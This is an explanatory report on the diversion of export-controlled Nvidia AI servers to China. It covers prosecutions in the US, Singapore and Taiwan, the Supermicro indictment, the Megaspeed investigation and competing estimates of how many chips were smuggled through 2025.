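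Authorities arrested Zheng on 22 March 2026, more than two years after the suppliers had turned the orders down, and the other two surrendered three days later. In May, Zheng was being held without bail, and the government had until June to decide on formal charges. The allegations concern a conspiracy, so prosecutors don't need to show that any chip reached China.

### Prosecutions in Singapore and Taiwan

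Singapore has pursued its largest case of this kind, involving about $390 million, as fraud. In February 2025, prosecutors charged three men with deceiving server suppliers about who would use the machines. Ministers said that the servers had gone on from Singapore to Malaysia, but that they did not know whether Malaysia was the final destination. The alleged offence is lying to the suppliers, so Singapore can prosecute without enforcing American export controls, and a conviction would not establish that the servers reached China. Also in February, police and customs opened a wider investigation, which included possible false declarations by Megaspeed.

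Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, also used domestic law, charging eight people with breach of trust and forging documents on 24 August 2026, and a ninth in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The defendants include a distribution manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan branch and the chief executive of Albatron Technology, a Supermicro distributor, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026).

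The group allegedly tried to send 130 B300 servers to China, and 74 arrived. Fifty of these went through Indonesia, eight went through Japan and then Hong Kong, and 16 went directly, according to PBS. The other 56 never left Taiwan. When investigators made the first detentions in the case in May, prosecutors said the exporters had declared a false product name and a destination in Northeast Asia. They valued the servers at about NT$10 million ($312,500) each, according to Focus Taiwan's *Three detained over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips to Hong Kong*. At that price, the 74 servers would be worth about $23 million.

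Supermicro says its cooperation with the authorities led to the arrests of its two former employees. Prosecutors call the Nvidia manager, surnamed Chang, the key figure because he authorised the release of the chips, and they are seeking the maximum sentence of five years for him and three others. If they are right, the main obstacle was the suppliers' checks rather than customs in Indonesia and Japan, and the group used insiders to get past those checks.

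| Case | Goods | Route | Value | Evidence or exposure | Status by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | AI chips, at least 21 shipments | Singapore, Malaysia | Tens of millions of dollars | Payments, phones | Two charged; one probably sentenced |
| Earthmade | Servers with A100, H100 and other Nvidia chips | Malaysia, Singapore | Over $300m | Bank records, emails | Owner charged |
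| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s; later orders stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | $3.89m in transfers from China | Source not disclosed | Four charged |
| Hao Global | H100s and H200s | US warehouses, Hong Kong, China | At least $160m, including attempts | Detained goods | Owner pleaded guilty; two others charged |
| Zheng, Kelly and English | 750 servers ordered, none obtained | Thailand | $170m | Reports by suppliers | Arrested on a complaint |
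| Singapore fraud case | AI servers | Singapore, Malaysia | About $390m | Police investigation | Three charged; no outcome confirmed |
| Keelung | 130 B300 servers, 74 delivered | Indonesia; Japan and Hong Kong; direct | About $40m at the May valuation | Seizure, company cooperation | Nine charged |

The values in the table are not comparable because some are order prices, others are the money a company received, and the Hao Global figure includes chips that may never have left the United States.

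### What trade records and court cases miss

C4ADS used customs data, which don't depend on prosecutors, to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or $268,000 each on average, which is close to the price of one eight-chip server. Their total value was less than that of two orders the size of Earthmade's, which was for 27 servers.

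C4ADS could count only chips that the records named, so it would have missed a crate of H100s declared as generic computer parts. Its small total is therefore a poor guide to the size of the trade. The American and Taiwanese cases often involve false descriptions, so they probably overlap very little with the shipments C4ADS counted. An exporter in India has less reason to hide the chips' real name from Indian customs if the shipment breaks only an American rule. The records do not rule out US licences for some shipments, although BIS's default was to refuse them.

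None of the prosecutions above involves a route through Vietnam or India, probably because American prosecutors mostly charge people they can arrest. All five US cases have defendants living in the United States, and four centre on an American company that bought or tried to buy the goods. A company in Ho Chi Minh City that buys a server from an Asian distributor and sends it to Shenzhen may break the same re-export rule, but the Justice Department could not easily arrest anyone involved. One of the men charged in the Supermicro case, the former head of the company's Taiwan office, lives in Taiwan and remains at large.

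The Keelung case suggests some of what this leaves out. Its defendants worked in Taiwan and shipped the servers from there, and they face trial because Taiwanese law punishes forged documents and breach of trust. If the suppliers' staff had not been involved and the papers had been accurate, local prosecutors would have had much less to charge them with. Chinese buyers are also left out. The American filings mention payments from China and employees of a Chinese AI company, but the defendants are the people who bought, relabelled or shipped the chips.

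The cases also lag behind the market. Most investigations take years, David Rybicki, a defence lawyer at K&L Gates, told Gerut, so those under way now may not produce charges for several more. *5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper on locating chips, notes that investigators pieced together the ALX and Earthmade routes from shipping and payment records long after the goods had gone. The US cases in the table mainly involve A100, H100 and H200 chips, though the Earthmade indictment also covers servers with the RTX 5090, a graphics chip from the Blackwell generation. In the table, only the Taiwanese case is known to involve Blackwell data-centre chips, which Chinese distributors were already selling by May 2025.

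## Diversion through data-centre companies in Southeast Asia

A trading company that orders AI servers has to tell the seller who will use them, and in most of the cases above prosecutors say the answer was false. A company that rents out computing power can name itself as the user. It has an ordinary reason to order thousands of servers, and its customers connect over the internet, so the seller may deal only with the company. Until the November 2026 rule, it also usually needed no US licence.

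### Why a data centre is good cover

Such a company orders in bulk, so it usually buys directly from Nvidia or a server maker. It may become one of the seller's best customers, and the sales staff will want its next order to ship.

A company can also divert some of its chips while running a working data centre with the rest. Suppose a company in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, buys 1,000 servers, rents out 700 and sends 300 to Shenzhen. A visitor would find staff, paying customers and rows of running machines, and would have to count the servers and identify each one to notice that 300 were missing. Even then, there might be an innocent explanation, because companies move servers between buildings or store them until the power is connected.

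Payments from China were damaging evidence against ALX Solutions, but they are weaker evidence against a data-centre company, which may be lawfully renting computing power to Chinese firms. Investigators also have to show that chips were diverted.

### The Supermicro indictment

In the largest American case, the buyer claimed to be the user of the servers but allegedly had nowhere to run them. The indictment, unsealed in federal court in Manhattan on 19 March 2026, charges three people connected with Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, sat on the company's board and was senior vice-president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The March charges were conspiracy to violate export controls, which carries up to 20 years in prison, and conspiracies to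 smuggle goods and to defraud the United States, which carry up to five years each.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes an alleged scheme in which the people selling the servers recruited the customer themselves. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China, and told executives of a Southeast Asian company, which prosecutors call Company-1, to order servers as though for its own use. Supermicro often assembled the machines in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

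Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often mistake this total for the value of the servers smuggled to China. The Justice Department gives a diversion figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. At roughly $300,000 per server, close to the prices in the Earthmade and Keelung cases, $510 million would buy about 1,700 servers and $2.5 billion would buy more than 8,000. An FBI official's reference to "hundreds of servers" in the Justice Department's announcement therefore looks too low.

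The Justice Department doesn't explain the surge in the spring of 2025. One possible reason is that a Biden administration rule, due to take effect on 15 May, would have limited chip exports to countries such as Thailand and Malaysia. The Trump administration dropped it that week.

Company-1 was already a large Supermicro customer before spring 2025. CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* reports that Company-1 ranked eleventh among Supermicro's customers by profit in the last quarter of the 2024 fiscal year, bringing in about $99.7 million in revenue. In spring 2025, sales to Company-1 came to five times that amount in about three weeks. Over 2024 and 2025, one in every 20 dollars that Supermicro earned came from Company-1, according to The Wire China (2026).

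### Holds, audits and dummy servers

As Company-1's purchases grew, Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), an account based on the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted and that the defendants pressed some of the compliance staff to approve shipments. Prosecutors also say that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it appear Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases.

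When Supermicro audited Company-1 in August 2025, the $510 million of servers had been gone for about three months. The defendants had allegedly filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working copies. According to the indictment, as quoted by the Californian television station KEYT, Sun sent photos and videos of the copies to an auditor who was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by Company-1.

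US Commerce Department officials arranged their own inspection in December 2025. Beforehand, Sun and another broker allegedly set out some of the same dummies in a warehouse, using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto them. Surveillance cameras recorded them. Sun also allegedly made false statements to a Commerce officer during the inspection.

According to prosecutors, Supermicro staff were suspicious enough to stop shipments but lacked the authority to keep them stopped when a co-founder and board member wanted them to go, and at least one of the people sent to check was allegedly compromised. This account only partly supports a comment quoted in Fortune (2026) that the company's compliance function apparently did not detect the scheme. In the Zheng case, by contrast, a supplier could not verify the declared user in Thailand and the order fell through, according to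 the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. The Zheng group had no known ally inside that supplier.

### The replies, and a guilty plea

Prosecutors have not named Company-1, but press reports identify it as OBON, a Bangkok-based company, and name the Chinese internet group Alibaba as one of the buyers. Alibaba denies receiving the banned hardware, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. The indictment charges no company, so the reports about OBON and Alibaba are less well established than the allegations against the three men.

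Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote to stakeholders that the company appeared to have been a victim of schemes that "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team" (Supermicro, 2026). The company put Liaw and Chang on leave and cut ties with Sun the day the indictment became public, and Liaw left the board the next day. A later review for the board found no evidence that current senior managers, who no longer included Liaw, had known of the scheme, according to a Fortune report relayed in UA.News' *Supermicro appoints Mark Long as CFO*. In October a shareholder sued the company's directors and officers, accusing them of enabling the scheme (Lotshaw, 2026, *Super Micro Board Sued Over Alleged China Diversions*).

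The conviction reported in October 2026 was a guilty plea by Sun, and no jury has heard the case. On 8 October he admitted the three conspiracy counts and a new count of obstructing justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* and other reports. His plea makes it much harder to argue that there was no scheme, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang knew. Sun has an agreement with prosecutors, who have not disclosed whether he will testify. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.

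Liaw was arrested in March, shortly before black-market prices rose in China. He has pleaded not guilty and is free on a $5 million bond. Tom's Hardware gave his trial date as 2 November. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, reports that the court has since moved it to March 2027, after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had subpoenaed Supermicro for material that might matter to the defence. Patel's outlet is minor, but the UA.News report confirms the subpoena, which covers the company's compliance programme and internal controls. Chang was still a fugitive at the last report.

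### An earlier order in Malaysia

Before the Supermicro case became public, the technology news site The Information reported a smaller case of the same method, in which a Chinese appliance company obtained 2,400 chips, enough for 300 servers, through Malaysia. This appears to be the $120 million order on Epoch AI's list that Nvidia staff had to inspect. If so, the price was $50,000 per chip, or $400,000 per server, well above what Earthmade allegedly paid. The difference probably includes the middlemen's share.

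The order was about a fifth the size of the shipments that allegedly left Company-1 in three weeks, but the buyer also needed someone to show the seller's staff a plausible installation in Southeast Asia for chips that a company in China had paid for. Such an inspection shows where the servers are on the day of the visit, and nothing in the sale kept them there. The account comes from news reports and has not been tested in court, so it is weaker evidence than Sun's plea, but it suggests that the inspection problem existed before Company-1's orders became so large.

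### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is harder to judge than Company-1 because it seems to have run a real business. Its website describes it as an Nvidia Cloud Partner offering access to H100 and Blackwell systems, and its accounts show substantial revenue. No court has convicted anyone over its purchases, and Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) found no report of criminal charges against the company.

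The suspicion rests largely on the gap between the 136,000 Nvidia chips that press accounts say Megaspeed imported and the roughly 86,000 that have been catalogued. That leaves about 50,000 chips, or more than 6,000 servers, with no public record of their location.

The company's ownership is also unclear. Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its present name in March 2023, when Alice Huang, a Hong Kong resident, became its controlling shareholder. Later that year her shares went to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company. C4ADS could not establish who ultimately controls Swiftdata, but believed that Huang might have kept some influence over Megaspeed, according to The Financial Express' *Alice Huang barred from Singapore*. Business filings show that she stopped being managing director in November 2023, yet American agencies describe her as chief executive in June 2025. Megaspeed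 says she left in August 2025.

Under the headquarters test, prosecutors could have a case against Megaspeed if it had a Chinese parent, even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia.

Megaspeed's accounts are odd but not conclusive. Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026) reports that the company's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, while its revenue rose from zero to $294 million. Three billion dollars would buy about 100,000 chips at $30,000 each, which is roughly consistent with Megaspeed having bought most of the chips in question. But it recorded spending less than $1 million in cash on investing activities in 2024. Someone else must have financed nearly all of the equipment, perhaps through supplier credit, leases or customers' deposits, but the published figures don't identify the source.

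Public attention came late, and mostly because of an alleged affair. In late October 2026, news organisations reported that American authorities suspected Alice Huang of helping China get round the export controls, and that she had had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He resigned on 12 November and was back in the post by the end of the month. The Business Times' *US agents, Singapore officials conducted Megaspeed check in June 2025* reports that Beijing rejects the allegation that she is a spy and that Reuters could not verify it. These reports do not establish where the servers are.

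### What the investigations have found

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing what it called suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to the company, and in June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list. On 24 June, American officials inspected Megaspeed in Alice Huang's presence, and Singapore police questioned her the same day. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Neither department has published the inspection's findings.

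Singapore is investigating whether servers that companies bought and exported through Singapore to Malaysia then went somewhere other than the declared destination. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports the Home Affairs Ministry's account of the result so far. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to show Huang had committed an offence over the declarations. They gave her a stern warning for understating her role in the company, and Singapore barred her from returning. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

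On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. The department will presume that their licence applications should be refused. AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026) reports that US authorities allege Megaspeed diverted chips to China. In the rule itself, however, the department refers to a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion and does not claim that any took place.

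One of the six others, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to CNBC. Alibaba says that Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will pursue all legal avenues to protect its rights. A Commerce official said that all six had some link to Megaspeed, according to HeadTopics' *US adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist over Nvidia AI chip diversion probe*. The official didn't specify the link, which could be as simple as a contract to rent computing power.

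### Other explanations for the gap

Some of the 50,000 chips may only appear to be missing. Import records list what shippers declared, and a server that crosses a border twice can be counted twice. If the catalogue is older than the latest import records, it will also omit machines that arrived after it was compiled.

Others may be in storage. The boxes that Nvidia could not open at one Megaspeed site may have held servers waiting for a building or a power connection. After the Supermicro indictment, though, inspectors have good reason to look inside such boxes.

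Megaspeed may also have sold or moved servers to other companies in the region, which could have been lawful under the earlier rules. Renting chips to Chinese customers would explain the company's Chinese connections but not the absent machines, since rented chips stay where they are.

The remaining possibility is that some of the chips went to China. That would fit the suspicious activity that Commerce reported, the opaque ownership and the Singapore police's interest in what happened after Malaysia. Each of those facts also has an innocent reading, and the gap in the count is better evidence than any of them. But 50,000 is not an estimate of how many chips Megaspeed may have smuggled, because some of the explanations above may account for much of the gap.

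Sellers' records should show the serial numbers of the servers that went to Megaspeed. Inspectors could settle most of the question by matching these against the machines running in its data centres. They would need to see the machines working, because labels can be moved, as prosecutors say Sun's were. Malaysian export records, electricity bills and customer contracts would help explain any missing servers.

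Singapore has been trying to get some of this evidence. Its Home Affairs Ministry says that Supermicro gave police only "limited cooperation" and that the American authorities have given little help despite repeated requests since September 2025. Supermicro says it has been responsive to Singapore, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer*. If the two governments shared the evidence they already hold, they might be able to establish, without another raid, whether the chips are missing.

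### Should the sellers have noticed?

American officials have faulted Nvidia as well as its customers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent asked on CNBC whether Nvidia knew its client and had made a robust effort to avoid selling to "what were obviously pass-through shell companies". Officials also say that a seller should compare a customer's orders with its electricity supply, which limits how many servers a data centre can run. Nvidia responds that a start-up's rapid growth is not in itself a red flag.

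A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts at full load. At that rate, Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 servers and need about 170 megawatts before cooling, while the 86,000 that have been catalogued would need roughly 110 megawatts. Company-1's purchases would have needed more than 80 megawatts. These figures are rough, and Blackwell servers draw more, but an electricity supply of that size requires substations and contracts with a power company, which a seller can ask to see.

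Nvidia is right about growth, since many companies that rent out AI computing power are young, and a rule against selling to fast-growing ones would exclude a large part of the market. But a company's growth doesn't show whether it has the capacity to run the chips it buys. A two-year-old company with a 200-megawatt connection could run everything that Megaspeed imported, but a company with 20 megawatts could not, however long established. BIS advised in May 2025 that data centres should confirm their capacity in writing, during the same weeks in which the $510 million of servers was allegedly leaving for China.

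The power check has practical limits. Companies often order chips before a building is finished, so a shortfall in power when they order may be temporary. A buyer that uses several suppliers, as Megaspeed reportedly did, can also place orders that each look reasonable but are far too large in total. Nvidia is better placed than any server maker to add up the orders, though it says it sees little of what happens after its first sale.

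Documents can also be forged. The false leases in the Supermicro indictment suggest that someone at the company had asked Company-1 about its capacity, or that the defendants expected the question, so the warning sign was not obscure. The check failed because the evidence came from the customer, with help from the seller's own manager, rather than from a landlord or power company.

It is harder to tell whether the power check would have caught Megaspeed, because its total capacity is not public. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, yet in December 2025 it was still citing its site visits as evidence that nothing was wrong. It may have stopped sales as a precaution, without having found any diversion, because the Commerce Department had requested records a month earlier. But large quantities of Nvidia technology kept reaching Megaspeed for months afterwards, presumably through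 other sellers or from earlier orders. The Commerce Department knew of the suspicions throughout that period and didn't put Megaspeed on the Entity List until November 2026, so officials who now call the signs obvious have to explain their own delay as well as Nvidia's.

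## How many chips are smuggled and how much is detected

The cases described so far are only those that were detected, so estimates of the whole trade also have to allow for undetected shipments. Researchers can work from either end of the route. At the export end, they add up the chips known to have left lawful channels and scale up the total for undiscovered cases. At the Chinese end, they multiply the number of dealers by a typical dealer's sales. The two estimates should roughly agree, because every smuggled chip leaves one market and enters the other.

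In an April 2026 study, Epoch AI used both methods to estimate that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% probability that the true figure was between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

### Chips missing from lawful channels

The export-end estimate starts with 12 public allegations that Epoch AI took from indictments and press investigations. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100-equivalents) and the chips missing from Megaspeed's data centres (111,000) make up almost nine-tenths of that total.

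Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have reached China. For Supermicro, Epoch AI used a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion for the value of the diverted servers, because the indictment alleges that most of Company-1's servers went to China but gives no total. For Megaspeed, it used a range from no chips to all 50,000. It then applied a general discount, assuming that such reports are about 80% accurate (range 61% to 94%).

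In a rough calculation using the middle of each range, Supermicro falls to about 106,000 H100-equivalents and Megaspeed to about 55,000, while the other ten cases add 30,000. Cutting the sum by a fifth leaves about 153,000 that were reported and probably arrived. Dividing that by the detection rate gives the total number smuggled. If a quarter of the smuggled chips have been detected, for instance, the total is four times the reported amount.

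| Detection rate | Total if every allegation is true (282,000 reported) | Total after the discounts (153,000 reported) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8 million | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 1.1 million | 610,000 |
| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 80% | 350,000 | 190,000 |

Epoch AI combined the ranges with a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws a random value from each range and calculates the total. Its median for the export end was about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The uncertainty is lopsided because, as the table shows, lowering the detection rate from 25% to 10% adds about 900,000 to the discounted total, while raising it from 25% to 60% removes only about 350,000.

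At 60%, the discounted total is smaller than the 282,000 on the list, because the discounts remove more than the undetected cases add. Epoch AI calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. The export-side evidence alone does not support that much confidence, because the simulation based on it gives about a one in twenty chance that the total is below 180,000.

### Where the detection rate comes from

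Nobody has measured the detection rate for smuggled AI chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of about 25% is based partly on detection rates for other offences, including 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers fraud a better guide than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can often reconstruct earlier deals from the offender's records. Its main text gives a range of 10% to 80%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60%, a discrepancy that affects only the low end of the estimated total number of smuggled chips.

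A bigger problem is that the estimate applies one detection rate to every kind of scheme. A $2.5 billion operation involves many employees, auditors and shipping documents, so it is probably easier to discover than a dealer who moves ten servers. If so, the undetected trade consists mostly of smaller shipments, and multiplying the Supermicro case by four would make the estimate too high, since it adds the equivalent of three undetected schemes of the same size. But some large schemes may be unusually well hidden because they stay inside one company.

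Trade records are little help in estimating how many chips are smuggled. Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* notes that one Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025. That is most of the $13.4 million that C4ADS (2026) found in customs data, so the total is weak evidence about the rest of the market.

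### Chips on sale in China

Grunewald and Fist developed the dealer method for their estimate of smuggling in 2024. They assumed that 38 to 150 vendors were selling restricted chips, or roughly half to double the 70 or so that The Wall Street Journal had found. They also assumed that each vendor sold 17 to 1,000 chips a month. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 75 vendors and 1,600 chips a year per vendor, which gives a total of 120,000 chips a year.

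The weak point of the estimate is the number of chips sold per vendor. News reports suggested an average of about 200 a year, the bottom of the assumed range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell 15,000 chips. Grunewald and Fist set the range higher because journalists had also found single orders of 2,000 to 4,800 chips. Those orders are good evidence that some vendors sell far more than the average, but nobody knows how many do.

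Epoch AI adapted the method for 2025. It widened the range for the number of vendors to 20–200 because journalists had published fewer counts that year. It also allowed for much larger sales during the American ban on the H20, to account for sellers as large as Gate of the Era, and scaled up the result to include chips that Chinese companies import without a dealer. Its median estimate for 2024 and 2025 together was about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

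This result allows a rough check of the 25% detection rate that Epoch AI assumed. If dealers and direct importers brought in 700,000 chips and about 153,000 of those appear in credible reports, the detection rate is about 22%, which is close to the assumed rate. The check is less convincing because the two figures don't come from separate evidence.

### How independent are the two ends?

Epoch AI combined its two estimates by averaging the simulated totals, giving more weight to the export-end estimate. The combined median of 660,000 is closer to the dealer estimate than the weights suggest, because both sets of results include some very high totals that pull the average up. Averaging also narrows the range, and the combined lower limit of 290,000 is higher than that of either estimate alone.

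Narrowing the range in this way makes sense if the two methods' errors are unrelated, because their average is then more reliable than either estimate. But five of the 12 allegations also appear in Epoch AI's list of sales inside China. The Financial Times' report of $1 billion of sales during the H20 ban mentioned Supermicro repeatedly, so some of those servers may be the ones in the Supermicro indictment. Epoch AI acknowledges this overlap. The range should therefore probably be wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million, especially at the low end.

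Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips made up roughly a third of China's computing power at the end of 2025. That share excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts the rented amount at about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. Including rented computing power would reduce the smuggled share to a little under a quarter.

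### Three estimates with shared sources

Grunewald and Fist estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. In October 2023 they had forecast a 50% chance that the number would exceed 12,500. The new estimate was 11 times that figure, largely because news organisations had since reported much bigger orders.

Their model also included data-centre companies that keep some of their servers and divert the rest. They assumed one to ten such companies, each buying 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year, but gave only a 20% chance that smugglers were using this route on a large scale in 2024. That estimate now looks too low, since Company-1 was already buying heavily that year and Megaspeed's imports had begun.

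After the Supermicro indictment of March 2026, ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, estimated that 452,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in 2024 and 2025. The total combines Grunewald and Fist's figure for 2024 with a median estimate of 312,000 for 2025. Before the indictment, the same simulation had given a median of 240,000 for 2025. One case raised the median by 30%, which shows how much these models depend on which cases become public.

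| Estimate | Chips in 2024 | H100-equivalents in 2025 | Total through 2025, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 140,000 | Not estimated | Not estimated |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from Grunewald and Fist | 312,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

Part of the gap between the two totals comes from how chips were converted into H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk counted each of the 140,000 chips in Grunewald and Fist's model as one H100, but about a third were older A100s. Epoch AI converts the same figure to only about 103,000 H100-equivalents. For 2025, Epoch AI assumed that half of the chips were Blackwells, a larger share than ChinaTalk did. Epoch AI's estimate of computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, while its chip count rose by only two-thirds, from 169,000 to 280,000.

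The three estimates are not independent, so their agreement is weak confirmation. ChinaTalk reuses Grunewald and Fist's number, and Epoch AI says their model strongly inspired its dealer estimate. All three also rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. If reporters interviewed unusually large dealers, the error affects all three estimates.

### Newer evidence and estimates for 2026

In November 2026, The Information alleged that at least 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth about $7.5 billion, had gone to China since 2023 through companies linked to Alice Huang. According to its breakdown, relayed in Mint's *Alice Huang used her relationship with Jensen Huang to move 240,000 Nvidia*, $4.6 billion of the chips went through Megaspeed and another $2 billion through Speedmatrix, a Malaysian company. The 240,000 figure is almost five times Epoch AI's upper estimate for Megaspeed.

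These chips may not all have reached China. The $4.6 billion matches the reported value of all Megaspeed's imports, including about 86,000 chips that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites. Protos' *How Alice Huang helped Nvidia with Chinese export restrictions* describes Speedmatrix as Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, so the two sums may overlap. It also reports that Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Even a proven case of that size would not necessarily raise the estimated total by 240,000. The models already include a large amount of undetected smuggling, so a new case may only move chips from the undetected part of the estimate to the detected part. The total should rise only if the case is larger than the models predicted.

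SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, instead tracks how many AI chips manufacturers produce and where they go. It estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China in recent years, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. Tom's Hardware converts this into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s, using the rated power of the chips alone. But a whole server needs about 1.25 kilowatts per H100, so 1.5 gigawatts would run about 1.2 million H100s, and fewer if the figure includes cooling. That is still nearly twice Epoch AI's median, though SemiAnalysis's estimate covers most of an extra year. SemiAnalysis has not disclosed the number of chips or the mix of models, so outsiders cannot check the figure.

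In a scenario about export policy, the Institute for Progress assumed that 276,000 chips would be smuggled in 2026, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). That is 4% of planned American chip production. The figure was not derived from cases or sales in 2026.

Loan documents may eventually provide better evidence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* reports Bloomberg's finding that a Shanghai company had pledged a GB300 rack as collateral and identified it by serial number. ServerNews' *Китайскую любовницу Дженсена Хуанга связали с контрабандой чипов NVIDIA в КНР* reports that Chinese companies pledged 193 servers in related filings, including 22 that Dell had sold to Aperia, a Singapore company already on Epoch AI's list.

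With enough filings like these, researchers could estimate the detection rate from the share of servers found in China that came from schemes already known. Here the share would be 22 out of 193, or 11%, but the sample is too small to rely on, and it is unrepresentative because Bloomberg was looking at a site connected to a person already under suspicion. The other 171 servers may also have come from known schemes.

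Unemployment Labs, a non-profit research group, found numerical patterns typical of Blackwell chips in six Chinese AI models released since April 2026, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise*. The group tested its method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and identified the chips correctly every time. The patterns show which chips trained a model but not where the chips were, so the developers could have rented them in Malaysia.

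### Detected is not the same as stopped

A detection rate of 25% includes chips discovered after they reached China, so it does not mean that authorities stop a quarter of the chips. Earthmade allegedly sent its servers to China in 2023 and 2024, and its owner was arrested in October 2026. Epoch AI's April list did not include the case, so those chips counted as undetected then and count as detected now. The detection rate for any year's shipments can therefore keep rising long after the chips arrive, and shipments from 2025 have had less time to come to light than those from 2023.

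Interception is much rarer, and cases such as Janford and Keelung, where much of the cargo never left, probably make it look more common than it is. Agents can usually stop a shipment only when they already know something about the people behind it, so the share stopped in schemes that reach court is a poor guide to the share stopped in schemes nobody is watching. Epoch AI's list can't be used to estimate the interception rate either, because it leaves out attempts known to have failed.

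Customs officers sometimes find servers before they arrive. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian officers seized 30 servers containing advanced AI chips, worth about $12 million, at Kuala Lumpur's main airport, according to Mint. The shipment had come from one Asian country and was bound for another, which the officers did not name. Epoch AI's estimate of 280,000 smuggled chips in 2025 equals about 96 eight-chip servers a day. If the seized servers were on their way to China, they amounted to less than eight hours of smuggling at that rate.

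## What a middleman risks and how risk enters the price

When Malaysian officers seized 30 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport, somebody probably lost about $12 million. Even if the servers had got through, the people behind the shipment could have lost money, suppliers or their freedom years later. A middleman who expects such losses has to charge for them, so enforcement can make a smuggled server more expensive in China even when it arrives safely.

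### What there is to lose

Losing a server is a heavy loss because it costs far more than a middleman earns on it. A middleman who pays $300,000 for a server and clears 10% on each sale has to deliver ten more to make up for one that customs officers seize. Money can also disappear before any goods move. Prosecutors say that Tommy Shad English had paid more than $20 million by January 2024 toward the 750 servers he never received, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026). It is unclear what became of the money. A buyer would find it awkward to sue for a refund if the order had collapsed over doubts about who would use the servers.

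Partners may cheat a middleman or become witnesses against him. A broker who pays for servers that don't exist can hardly sue over an illegal deal, and Grunewald and Fist think it likely that some of the Chinese listings they found were fake or offered counterfeit goods. EconoTimes reports that the plea agreement of Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, the broker in the Supermicro case, requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask.

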